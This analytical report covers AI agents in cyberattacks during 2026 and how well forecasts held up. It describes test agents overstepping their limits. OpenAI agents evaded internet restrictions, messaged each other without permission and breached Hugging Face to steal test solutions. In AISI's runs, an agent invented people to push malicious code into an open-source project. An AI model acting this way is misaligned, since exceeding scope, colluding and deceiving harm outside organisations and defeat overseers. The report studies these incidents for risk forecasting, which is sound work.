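Google's account of exploit_agent began with the attacker's own server, whereas Wiz, the cloud security company that had tested agents with Irregular, mostly starts from victims' systems. *ИИ ломает, ИИ ошибается, ИИ исправляется* (roughly, "AI breaks in, AI makes mistakes, AI corrects itself"; Antipov, 2026) reports that Wiz found signs of AI operating independently in three real attacks in October 2026. Correcting a mistake within seconds is a useful clue, since a simple script usually repeats a failed command or stops, and a person takes longer to read the error and respond, but it does not prove that no one was supervising.

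At the end of October, *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms* (Read and McCarthy, 2026) listed nine companies offering tools for AI developers that had disclosed security incidents that month. Wiz linked these incidents to a wave of attacks using agents. Three more companies soon disclosed incidents but gave no technical details, so outsiders could not judge whether agents were involved. By 23 November, vendors had disclosed another 20 incidents that Wiz considered related, according to *Agentic Attacks in the Wild* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026).

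These attacks succeeded against real companies, so they are better evidence of use and harm than any test on a practice network, but weaker evidence about autonomy. A company that announces a break-in normally describes what the intruder reached and which customers need to act. It often doesn't know whether a person was choosing each step.

McCarthy and Ramati describe in more detail a campaign they call ARTEX-Harvester. Between late October and mid-November, Wiz connected it with varying confidence to activity at more than a dozen organisations. The operator's agents tried many ways into many organisations at once. McCarthy and Ramati describe one success, in which the intruder began with stolen credentials, copied private code and secrets, and gained administrative control of a group of the victim's cloud servers.

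That success involved a series of steps, some run in parallel, in which each discovery made the next possible. Expert help was valuable for similar work in several research demonstrations. But the published account describes what happened in the victim's systems, not what the operator told the agents, so it doesn't show whether the operator or the agents recognised the opportunities. Many attempts in the campaign also failed, and McCarthy and Ramati do not give the totals needed to calculate a success rate.

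They warn against treating all ARTEX activity as one campaign, because the software has hundreds of modified copies and unrelated operators use it. One operator, the Chinese state-aligned group Storm-0940, tried to use it against software suppliers to reach their customers. If several unrelated groups succeeded with such a scaffold, one group's exceptional skill would be a less likely explanation for the results, although the operators could still differ greatly in how much they steer the software.

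Wiz's reports are not fully independent of Google's. McCarthy and Ramati call Google Threat Intelligence Group an internal partner and worked with it on its reports about agent frameworks. *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) provides some corroboration from a competitor. Their team at Unit 42 also tracked campaigns in which attackers used autonomous agents to automate intrusions across several platforms, using standard tools and leaving distinctive traces. All of these companies sell security products, so they all have a reason to stress the threat.

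### Inferring the human share from traces

Investigators usually arrive after an attack, so they can't watch the operator's screen. What they can infer about human involvement depends on which records they have.

| Investigator | Main records | What these can show | What these can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, espionage campaign | Use of Claude | Instructions and approvals given to Claude | Work done without Claude |
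| Talos | Prompt logs and files left on computers | What people asked for and approved in advance | Attackers who left no files |
| Google, exploit_agent | An exposed server | How the operator built the system | Manual work done elsewhere |
| Wiz, ARTEX-Harvester | Activity in victims' systems | Timing, labels and changes of approach | What the operator told the agents |

Speed is the most common clue to how autonomously an AI acted. Anthropic argues that a rate of several operations per second proves that the attackers it described were not using Claude as an interactive assistant. No person could have entered the commands one at a time at that rate, but the rate is weak evidence of who directed the attack.

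Suppose one agent runs for four hours alone, and another runs for the same time with a specialist who suggests a new approach every half hour. Each performs two operations per second, or 28,800 in total. The specialist's eight suggestions might be the reason the second attack succeeded, but the victim's logs would look almost the same for both, because an agent working alone can also act fast and occasionally change direction.

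In the ARTEX-Harvester campaign, the agents labeled accounts and other items they created with words such as "pentest" and with rising task numbers. McCarthy and Ramati used the numbers, among other signals, to connect activity at different victims. The labels are good evidence that an agent framework was involved, since a human intruder has no reason to advertise the attack, but they don't show whether a person or the software chose each task.

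Long periods of activity would be more informative. If an attack runs for several days without a break, responds sensibly to new obstacles at all hours and targets many organisations at once, a single operator can't be steering all of it closely. A large team working in shifts could produce the same pattern, so investigators would still need some idea of the group's size.

The best records come from attackers' mistakes. ARTEX originally made its control panel accessible from the internet by default, and many operators never changed this. In one case, McCarthy and Ramati compared the operator's leaked logs with activity in the victim's systems. Such a comparison can show which steps followed a person's instruction and which the agent chose.

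Cases like this are probably not representative, because people who leave their control panels open may also be less skilled or less careful in other ways. The known attacks may be unrepresentative for a similar reason. Google says that present frameworks "trade stealth for velocity", so investigators can recognise them by their conspicuous activity. It expects later versions to be stealthier and to need fewer people. If that happens, investigators could attribute fewer attacks to agents even while the real number rises.

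## Test agents that attacked real organisations without being told to

Investigators of criminal attacks rarely know what the operator told the agent. In the summer of 2026, several AI developers and testers investigated attacks by agents they had been running themselves, so they had the instructions, the settings and much of the agents' recorded reasoning. In each case, agents went beyond the intended limits of a test and attacked organisations that had not agreed to take part. These accidents are evidence of what agents can do to real targets when nobody is steering them towards an attack.

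### The Hugging Face breach

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were taking ExploitGym, an 898-task test of whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, most of the activity came from an unreleased research model, which the company had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public with safeguards, played a smaller part. The agents inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to their tasks and went looking for them.

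The models ran their own commands on 41 of the workers that process datasets on Hugging Face's live platform, and took full control of at least one machine. They also downloaded four private code repositories and gained the equivalent of administrator access to a cluster of machines. OpenAI (2026) said in its first statement that the models obtained test solutions directly from Hugging Face's production database. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence that the intruder had altered the public models or datasets that users download.

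The evidence about GPT-5.6 Sol is weaker. One of its agents repeated an attack that another agent had already worked out and ran code on one worker, but Hugging Face's systems blocked its attempts to reach further. Forecasters should therefore be more cautious about using the breach to judge models that were on sale in July. This caution matters less now, because newer public models have solved AISI's Zero Energy range, which Sol could not solve.

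Both companies concluded that the agents had acted without human direction. Hugging Face described the intrusion as "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system" before it knew who was responsible. OpenAI later found that its agents had taken credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced in response to the breach. OpenAI could also see from its own records what it had asked the agents to do. Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), a review by corporate security chiefs, also states that no human directed the attack.

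Because the victim and the developer each had their own records, this account is easier to trust than Anthropic's account of the 2025 espionage campaign. *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, an early commentary from the SANS Internet Storm Center, advised readers to treat OpenAI's disclosure as marketing until someone independent had corroborated it. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, have since done some of that corroboration, though *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (Axios, 2026) reports that they had only six days on OpenAI's premises.

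Greenblatt (2026), one of these researchers, reports that about 1,200 agents in separate test runs exchanged messages without permission and that 700 of them joined the attack. Until then, people had usually assumed that only one or two agents were involved, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Agents could build on what others had found, much as one model in RAND's retest benefited from another's progress. Because the breach was the work of a large group, it does not show how likely a single agent would be to succeed from a fresh start.

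### How fast the attack was

Hugging Face wrote that autonomous attack tools operate at "machine speed", and part of the intrusion was fast. OpenAI found that the agents went from running code on one worker to having administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours.

The attack as a whole was much slower. The agents first reached the internet on 8 July, ran their first commands on Hugging Face's systems on 11 July and were still active there on 13 July. Hugging Face later recovered about 17,600 of their actions, spanning roughly four and a half days, according to a reconstruction that skybrian quotes in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. That is an average of about 160 actions an hour, or fewer than three a minute, across all the agents. The agents were faster in busy periods, and the count leaves out actions that Hugging Face could not recover,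 but a team of human hackers could have kept up a similar pace.

OpenAI also had earlier chances to intervene. WeLiveSecurity, a news site run by the security company ESET, argues that the attack was not too fast to stop, because the timeline OpenAI presented at the Black Hat conference started in May. Agents were already evading limits on their internet access that month. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI took the affected system offline and added protections, then resumed testing on 7 July.

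It did not detect the new activity until 19 July, six days after the intrusion into Hugging Face had ended. Two days earlier, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data. Both sides were slow to detect the activity, which gave the agents more time than a more alert defender might have.

### AISI's incident

Later in July, agents that AISI was testing took action against real people and organisations. Unlike most accounts of real attacks, AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives the total number of runs. AISI ran a cyber evaluation 122 times with seven models and found 19 actions outside the test's scope, spread across 10 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

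| Model | Runs | Runs with out-of-scope conduct | Out-of-scope actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 went out of scope in about 21% of its runs, but this is a poor estimate of how often it would do so elsewhere because the runs were not independent. Most of the out-of-scope actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind.

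In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented people to argue for accepting it. A human maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, although it says that several attempts came close to succeeding and that stopping them depended on human vigilance.

The failures make this weaker evidence of capability than the Hugging Face breach. But one refusal doesn't show that such an attempt would usually fail, and an attacker could approach many projects.

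AISI's incident is more informative about what agents will try. The agents had permission to attack a simulated network, and OpenAI (2026) says their instructions named several systems as out of scope. Nobody had suggested deceiving a real person. But AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access without telling them how they could use it, and it cannot yet say when the agents understood that their targets were real.

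### Incidents at Anthropic, Meta and elsewhere

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models gained access to three organisations' real systems. The most serious case exposed several hundred rows of real data. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left the connection open.

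Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but this is not a success rate for attacks, because most runs never involved a real target. The models also relied on basic weaknesses such as poor passwords, so their success adds little to what planned tests had already shown. It is better evidence about the victims' security, since neither of the two organisations Anthropic had reached had noticed the intrusion.

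On 5 August, Meta said that one of its models had hacked another company during testing (Reuters, 2026, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*). A spokesperson blamed another misconfiguration by Irregular (quoted in Willison, 2026, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). OpenAI disclosed a similar case at Irregular. Google did the same in September, when it confirmed that Gemini models had broken into three companies in May, reportedly without taking any information (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*). Four developers reported such cases, but they shared a tester, so the cases are not four independent signs that agents tend to attack outsiders.

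The list of published cases is probably also incomplete. Willison notes in *20 posts tagged “accidental-cyberattacks”* (2026) that Google had known about its incidents since July but disclosed them only after a newspaper asked.

An agent can also cause such an incident when its assigned task isn't hacking. In June, an OpenAI agent got into the Australian government's Medicare statistics portal and accessed public and non-public files (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). The agent was working on a health research task at the time, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026).

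### Why the lack of steering matters

Specialist help can't explain the Hugging Face breach, though it may explain why an assisted demonstration succeeded. OpenAI's staff had not chosen the company as a target or planned an attack on it, and the instructions were generic. The protections staff added in early July were meant to stop agents from getting out at all. Apart from the research model's unusual training, the set-up was close to a test of unassisted capability as defined earlier.

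The agents also chose their own target, whereas people had chosen the target in every research demonstration described earlier. The agents' choice was easier than a criminal's, because they were already looking for something specific and only had to work out who might have it.

Suppose, for illustration, that a forecaster gives a 20% probability to the claim that current agents can break into a company like Hugging Face without human help. Agents usually stay within their limits, so even if the claim is true, the forecaster puts the chance of an accidental breach happening and becoming public at only 5%. If the claim is false, the chance of such a report is perhaps 0.1%, which allows for hidden help or a mistaken account. A reported breach therefore has a likelihood ratio of 50 and raises the forecast to about 93%. The steered success in the earlier example had a ratio of 1.5 and raised the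 same forecast only to 27%.

The large ratio applies to the claim that agents can do this at all, but not to a claim that they would succeed in half of their attempts, because a group of 700 agents could breach a target even if each agent had a very low success rate.

### How the tests differed from a criminal's attack

The models in these tests ran with reduced safeguards. OpenAI later found that the instructions and scaffold it uses in its products could make agents over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. This is reassuring about accidents among ordinary customers, but less so about misuse, because a criminal would tell the agent to attack. Filters that block hacking requests are a more relevant obstacle for criminals, and OpenAI says its filters would have flagged the ExploitGym work as unsafe.

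The agents also had ample computing power. Some of OpenAI's agents could reason for far longer than its products allow, and agents tended to be more likely to join in the attack when they reasoned more. OpenAI's report doesn't give the attack's cost, so a forecaster can't tell how many criminals could afford to repeat it.

Much of the pressure to cheat came from faulty tasks. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Some of these may be impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. In some of AISI's runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the rules. But other agents went out of scope even though they had what they needed to solve the task properly, so bad instructions only partly explain this behaviour.

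Better tasks would probably make such accidents rarer. They would do little to prevent misuse, since a criminal supplies the motive directly.

The breach is poor evidence about how much money an unattended criminal agent could make or how much damage it could do. No criminal chose the victim for profit, and Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". It also did not have to find a company likely to pay a ransom, sell what it took or keep its access for months.

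It is also uncertain how far the result applies to other victims. Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety asked in ABC News' *'A concern to all'* (2026) how a rural hospital could cope if a company as well secured as Hugging Face could not. But Hugging Face says the intrusion began at a point where AI platforms are "uniquely exposed", because they process data that outsiders upload. A hospital may have weaker defences but fewer entry points of this kind.

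### Proof of capability or failure of supervision

Some readers think these incidents prove that agents can carry out an intrusion from start to finish. OpenAI concludes that organisations should stop assuming that sophisticated attacks require continuous human direction. This is right for the Hugging Face breach, in which agents got into a live company, widened their access and took data they were looking for, with nobody guiding them. The SANS commentary called the techniques "mundane" and said only the autonomy was new, but that hardly weakens the conclusion, because criminals regularly succeed with ordinary techniques.

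Others see mainly a failure to supervise tests. WeLiveSecurity blames people for not setting clear boundaries or controlling how agents communicated. Anthropic considers its own incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Poor supervision explains most of what happened in the Irregular cases, where the connection was open and the targets were weak. At OpenAI, it explains why the agents had the opportunity and the time, but not how they got through another company's defences.

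The first reading matters mostly for forecasts of capability, and the second for forecasts of unintended harm. The Hugging Face breach should raise the capability forecast considerably, while the Anthropic and Meta cases should raise it only a little. For unintended harm, AISI's incident and the Medicare case are at least as informative as the Hugging Face breach. If poor supervision was the main cause, such accidents should become rarer as testers improve their controls, but Axios reports that researchers doubt better security controls alone will be enough as agents become more capable.

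OpenAI expects attackers to adopt similar groups of agents, but under either reading these incidents are weak evidence of how soon criminals will do so, because nobody involved had decided to attack anyone. Google's discovery of exploit_agent is better evidence, because its operator had built it to attack real organisations.

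## What followed earlier demonstrations and how forecasts fared

Forecasters can also look at whether capabilities first shown in earlier demonstrations later appeared in real attacks, and how long that took. The delay suggests how long defenders have to prepare. Measuring it requires the dates of the demonstration and the first real use, and for AI hacking both are often uncertain.

### From demonstration to real use

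The table lists the earliest well-documented dates for three abilities. It separates supervised from unattended use because criminals may supervise an agent's use of an ability long before they can leave the agent to use it alone.

| Ability | Assisted demonstration | Unassisted test success | Supervised real use | Unattended real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting known flaws | April 2024 | June 2026 | Possibly September 2025 | November 2026 |
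| Multi-step network intrusion | January 2025 | April 2026 | August 2025 | July 2026, by accident |
| Malware that consults a model while running | No firm date | No firm date | By May 2026 | No firm date |

For known flaws, the assisted demonstration is Fang and colleagues' 2024 test of GPT-4, the unassisted success is Xiao and colleagues' test on Firefox and Windows patches, and the unattended real use is exploit_agent. Unattended use came 31 months after the assisted demonstration but only five months after the unassisted test. Both figures depend on what counts as help. Nobody steered GPT-4 during its test, and the descriptions it received were public, so a forecaster could reasonably call that test unassisted too. The lag from unassisted success to unattended use would then be 31 months. If the 2025 espionage campaign exploited known flaws, supervised use began about 17 months after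 the GPT-4 test.

The network intrusion demonstration used Incalmo, a toolkit that turns a model's high-level instructions into specific commands. According to AI Risk Explorer's *An Inflection Point in AI-Led Cyberattacks*, models using Incalmo fully compromised five of ten test networks and partly compromised four more, but failed almost completely without it. Seven months later, in August 2025, Anthropic reported that criminals had used coding agents inside victims' networks during an extortion campaign.

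Criminals were therefore using AI in real attacks eight months before Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish AISI's 32-step range. The gap would be smaller with an easier test, because AI Risk Explorer also reports that Palisade Research had agents infiltrate a toy corporate network autonomously. A forecaster who expected the danger to begin only when models could cross a realistic network alone would have missed these attacks.

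The unattended breach of Hugging Face came in July 2026, three months after the AISI result, but no attacker was involved. exploit_agent followed in November. Published accounts leave unclear whether its agents also ran the later stages of the intrusions. If they did, criminal use came seven months after the AISI result.

The dates for malware are too incomplete to calculate a lag. Digital Watch's *Google warns adversaries are industrialising AI-enabled cyberattacks* describes Google's findings on PROMPTSPY, a program of this type. Google disabled the assets linked to PROMPTSPY and found no apps containing it in the Play store. May 2026 is only the latest possible date for first use, since earlier programs may have done the same thing. The distinction between assisted and unassisted hacking also fits malware poorly, because an installed program runs without its author, however much of it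 the author wrote.

All these lags could be too long or too short. Google announced exploit_agent in November, but the operator may have started using it months earlier, which would make the true lag shorter. Researchers also publish their tests some time after a model can first pass them, which would make the true lag longer.

The table also leaves out abilities that criminals have never used. Suppose researchers demonstrated ten abilities two years ago and criminals have since used three of them. The table would include only those three, so its average lag could be seven months even though most of the abilities have gone unused for two years.

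The dates also don't show that a demonstration led to an attack. AI Risk Explorer notes that the scaffold in the 2025 espionage campaign resembled existing proofs of concept. The attackers may have copied one, or they may have arrived at the same design independently because the models of the time needed the same kind of help. In the second case, withholding the demonstration would not have delayed them.

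### How often attackers use published flaws

Ordinary software flaws provide a much larger sample. *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* from VulnCheck, a company that tracks attacks on known flaws, lists 495 flaws for which evidence of exploitation first appeared in the first half of 2026. That number is 1.4% of the flaws published in the same six months, down from 1.9% a year earlier.

VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* explains that the 1.4% compares two counts from the same period. It is not the share of new flaws that attackers go on to use, because some of the 495 may be older flaws and attackers may still exploit some of the roughly 35,000 published in those months. The percentage can also fall while attacks increase. It peaked at 2.7% in late 2023, but the number of newly exploited flaws in early 2026 was 10% higher than in the previous six months.

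The number of published flaws grew faster. Loupia (2026), in *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* ("Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025"), reports that the 2026 total had passed 100,000 by mid-November and that researchers found most of these flaws with AI. If the share of published flaws that attackers exploit stayed at 1.4%, they would have started exploiting about 1,400 flaws in that time, compared with 884 in all of 2025.

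The closest equivalent to a demonstration is published exploit code for a software flaw. VulnCheck tracked more than 14,400 exploits in 2025, covering 10,480 of that year's flaws. Of the 884 flaws newly exploited that year, 47.7%, or about 422, had 2025 identifiers. Even if all 422 had published exploits, attackers were known to have used only about 4% of the 10,480. They were known to have used a little under 1% of the roughly 50,000 flaws recorded in 2025. Flaws with published exploits were therefore at most about five times as likely to be attacked as 2025 flaws overall. Part of that difference probably exists because attackers and exploit writers are interested in the same valuable targets.

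The 4% would be higher if it covered only exploits that work. Peterson (2026), in *Death By 20,000 PoCs*, reports that VulnCheck's reviewers accepted about 45% of new exploits on the code-sharing site GitHub in 2026, down from around 51% over the previous couple of years. The most common reason for rejection was missing exploit code, followed by AI-generated code that did not work as described. If only half of the 10,480 flaws had a working exploit, the upper limit would be about 8%.

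Attackers often exploit a flaw before anyone publishes the flaw or an exploit for it. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) found that 28.96% of the flaws newly exploited in 2025 were attacked on or before the day they were officially published, up from 23.6% in 2024. Of the 2025 flaws used in ransomware attacks, about a third still had no public or commercial exploit in January 2026. The absence of a public demonstration is therefore weak evidence that attackers lack an ability.

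Attackers have not so far exploited AI-discovered flaws unusually often. VulnCheck found evidence that 14 of 1,061 such flaws (1.3%) had been exploited in real attacks. One of its researchers concluded that AI was helping people find flaws more than exploit them, according to *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026). But these findings date from July, before attackers had had much time to use the flaws found that summer.

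### Why an ability is not like a flaw

These rates probably understate the chance that criminals will use a general AI ability at least once. A flaw affects particular products and loses its value as people install the patch, whereas the ability to turn patches into exploits applies to thousands of flaws and can't be removed by any single patch. If each of 100 flaws had an independent 1.4% chance of attack, the chance that attackers would use at least one would be about 76%. An ability that worked on all 100 would count as used after a single attack.

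AI abilities also become cheaper and more reliable as models improve, while a published exploit stays much the same. But an attacker can run a published exploit that day. A report on an AI ability may omit the scaffold, or the model may not be public, so some abilities could take longer than a typical exploit to appear in attacks.

Investigators can also recognise the use of a flaw more easily than the use of an AI ability. They can often match an intrusion to a particular bug, but it may contain no sign of whether a person or a model wrote the exploit. To calculate a comparable rate for AI, researchers would need a list of demonstrated abilities, including unused ones, and a reliable way to detect each one in an attack.

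### The PHP emergency of October 2026

The two PHP flaws patched on 21 October 2026, known as PHP2Shell, are a useful test of how well alarm predicts attacks. They were serious and affected software used across the web, and many in the industry prepared for mass exploitation.

*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the first attempt to exploit PHP2Shell came on 17 October, four days before the fixes. By 22 October, the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts, according to *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026). German, Dutch and Japanese officials had not yet seen one succeed, but some Japanese banks had already gone offline.

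The number of attempts was a poor guide to the number of capable attackers. CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026) counted 1,187 internet addresses sending attack requests over the first five days. About 130 new addresses appeared each day from Friday to Sunday, without the rapid growth that might follow the release of a reliable exploit. CrowdSec, which sells protection against such attacks, concluded that no public exploit yet worked reliably on a default PHP set-up. Otto likewise reported that most of the hundreds of purported exploits did not work.

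The first confirmed successful attacks were on decoy servers. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that Adel Karimi, a researcher at the AI company Perplexity, recorded 35 such attacks. Karimi had deliberately chosen a configuration that made the attack easier, so the results showed that attackers had working exploits but not that those exploits would succeed on ordinary sites. In another early warning, Unit 42 linked the flaws to an attack on a European government agency, but it withdrew the claim two days later because it could not confirm how the intruder had got in.

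On the afternoon of 26 October, according to SC Media UK, there were still no known public reports of a successful attack on a real organisation, although successful attacks had already occurred. *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026) describes a campaign, discovered by the Israeli security company Dream, in which a suspected Chinese attacker compromised 24 firewalls, mostly on 23 and 24 October. Dream thought the attacker probably still had access to the internal network of an organisation affiliated with the US government. Another company, GreyNoise, had seen at least six successful attacks.

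The attacker narrowed about 19,000 internet-facing firewalls to 240 targets and compromised roughly 10% of them. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) puts the number of compromised systems at 25. The success rate was far higher than the millions of failed attempts would suggest because the attacker had built an exploit for one particular product and tested it in advance. The article also reports that the attacker had installed Claude Code and that the style of nearly 40 scripts suggested AI help. These traces don't show how much of the exploit AI wrote, or whether the attacker could have managed without it. The case is good evidence that assisted attackers can move quickly, but it provides little evidence about unattended agents.

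The two counts published by the end of October add up to about 30 successes, if they do not overlap. The real total is probably higher, because Dream found its cases only by recovering the attacker's files. On 3 December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted.

The alarm was right that attackers would soon break in somewhere, which they did within three days, but wrong about immediate mass exploitation, at least for the first week. The error about mass exploitation is itself uncertain, because the alarm may have prevented attacks. Organisations that patched quickly or went offline were no longer targets, and nobody knows how many of them attackers would otherwise have reached.

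Who had the best exploit may also have mattered. The head of the security company Trail of Bits said his firm had a "production-grade" version that worked on standard configurations, but the firm had not released it. Someone may therefore have been able to attack ordinary sites even though mass exploitation did not occur.

### Forecasts of what AI could do

In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* said that "fully autonomous, end-to-end attacks have not been reported", as quoted by TechInformed. This statement described public evidence rather than making a forecast, and it was consistent with what Google was saying at the time. By November Google had announced that "the era of autonomous attacks has arrived", according to Matthews.

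The *International AI Safety Report* also explained that autonomous attacks remained limited because AI systems could not reliably carry out long, multi-stage attacks. Agents ran irrelevant commands, lost track of what they had done and failed to recover from simple errors. This explanation became outdated faster than the claim that autonomous attacks were limited. Within about two months Mythos Preview had completed AISI's 32-step range, and by November GPT-6.2 Astra was completing a harder one every time. A forecast that the limitation would last through 2026 would have been badly wrong.

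Extending past trends also gave dates that now look late. If an agent needs a 50% time horizon of one working month (192 hours) to run a long hacking campaign without human help, the number of doublings required is log₂(192/h), where h is the current horizon in hours. The trends available in March 2026 implied that agents would reach 192 hours between late 2028 and mid-2030. The first two rows of the table show that calculation, and the last two repeat it with later estimates of the doubling time.

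| Starting horizon | Doubling time | Doublings needed | Month-long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 6 hours 34 minutes, December 2025 | 7 months | 4.9 | Late 2028 |
| Hacking, 1 hour 20 minutes, mid-2025 | 8 months | 7.2 | Mid-2030 |
| Hacking, 1 hour 20 minutes, mid-2025 | 4.7 months | 7.2 | Mid-2028 |
| Software, 27 hours, November 2026 | 3.6 months | 2.8 | Autumn 2027 |

The newer doubling times bring the dates forward by about a year for software and two years for hacking. Neither original date has arrived, so this does not yet prove them wrong. The two software horizons come from different sets of tasks, and the third row assumes that the faster doubling time AISI measured at 80% success also applies at 50%. A month-long campaign might also require other abilities, such as avoiding human defenders for weeks. Slow progress in any of these could delay unattended campaigns even after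 agents can do a month of technical work.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre made a more cautious forecast, which AI Risk Explorer reports as considering "fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks" unlikely by 2027. Whether this forecast has already failed depends mostly on what counts as "advanced". exploit_agent probably does not qualify, because it attacked flaws that vendors had already patched. The Hugging Face breach is more likely to qualify, although it was an accident and some commentators considered its techniques ordinary.

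The centre also expected automation to make attacks larger and harder to detect. The prediction about scale fits the events of 2026 well, but the one about detection does not fit the early agent frameworks, which Google found to be fast but conspicuous. A single forecast can therefore predict one feature of an attack too late and another too early.

*AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, was much bolder. According to AI Risk Explorer's summary, agents in the scenario might approach the skill of the best human hackers by February 2027, with thousands of copies searching for and exploiting weaknesses in parallel. Two months before that date, the scenario looks plausible but unconfirmed. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI has given its newest models its highest rating for hacking ability. However, GPT-6 Astra solved none of Irregular's "Elite" challenges, and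 completing a practice network every time does not show that a model matches the best specialists.

Some predictions turned out well but are hard to score. After the 2025 espionage campaign, Chris Cochran of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, predicted copycats and systems that would combine several leading models to run complex operations with "almost no human friction". exploit_agent fits much of that description. But Cochran's prediction, as quoted, had no date or probability, so hardly any outcome could have proved it wrong.

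Forecasts about AI in general also tended to be too low. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of them. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd himself had predicted that the best score on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, would be 32% by the end of 2026, but models reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count they had reached $100 billion by July. The revenue shows that people adopted AI faster than expected, but neither revenue nor FrontierMath scores measure harm.

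### Forecasts of damage

Forecasts of damage should not get the same correction. *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that published software flaws rose 105% over the past year, while additions to the US government's catalogue of exploited flaws rose 37%. A forecast that attacks would grow in proportion to discoveries would have been considerably too high.

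The difference was even larger in Microsoft's monthly updates. Before June, Microsoft typically released about 100 security advisories a month. In September it released 975, three of them for flaws that attackers had already exploited, and in October it released 1,415, one of them for such a flaw. The counts of exploited flaws were made when each update was released, so they leave out flaws that attackers exploited later. Even so, the record number of discoveries was a poor indicator of immediate attacks.

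The number of exploited flaws is a rough measure of damage. One flaw in a popular product may cause more harm than a hundred in obscure programs, and attackers who use stolen passwords may not need a flaw at all. Damage could therefore have fallen or doubled while the number of exploited flaws rose 37%.

Actual use increased. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that Google Threat Intelligence Group counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The monthly rate rose by about two-thirds. The group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI was changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. Wiz linked attacks using agents to nearly 30 incidents at companies that offer AI development tools. Anyone who predicted that agents would remain experimental through 2026 was wrong about both their use and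 their capability.

Defenders can also make a damage forecast look wrong by acting on it. In May, Google announced that it had discovered an AI-developed zero-day exploit. It said the discovery may have prevented a planned wide-scale attack. A forecast of widespread damage from such an exploit would have been wrong, even if it correctly predicted that criminals would obtain one.

Talos expects the surge in newly discovered flaws to level off once AI has worked through the backlog of old code. If so, defenders might eventually have fewer flaws to fix. The prediction could be wrong if stronger models keep finding flaws that earlier ones missed, or if AI-written software adds new flaws faster than people remove old ones.

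The evidence suggests that many forecasts underestimated how fast AI capabilities would advance. It doesn't show whether damage forecasts have generally been too low or too high. The prediction of immediate mass attacks on PHP was too high, but it covered only one pair of flaws over a short period, and no total for the cost of AI-assisted attacks is available to compare with broader predictions.

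Forecasts of severe events are even harder to score. Halstead and Righetti's worm survey implies baseline probabilities of about 12% from the median expert and 5% from the median superforecaster for a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026. The probability of a year without such a worm is then about 88% on the expert forecast and 95% on the superforecaster one. The likelihood ratio is only about 1.08, so one year without such a worm would hardly show which forecast was better.

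### Hidden attacks and a small sample

The record is incomplete, and investigators see different parts of it. VulnCheck found about 83 newly exploited flaws a month in the first half of 2026, while Google's count averages about 18 a month from January through August. Google counted only flaws that were both disclosed and exploited within those eight months, which may explain part of the difference. A forecast of "100 exploited flaws by June" would have been far too low by VulnCheck's count but about right by Google's.

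Trends in reported attacks also depend on how well investigators recognise agents. Hidden successes can make the public record misleading even over a few days. In the PHP case, the record still showed no real victims after Dream's attacker had compromised most of the 24 firewalls.

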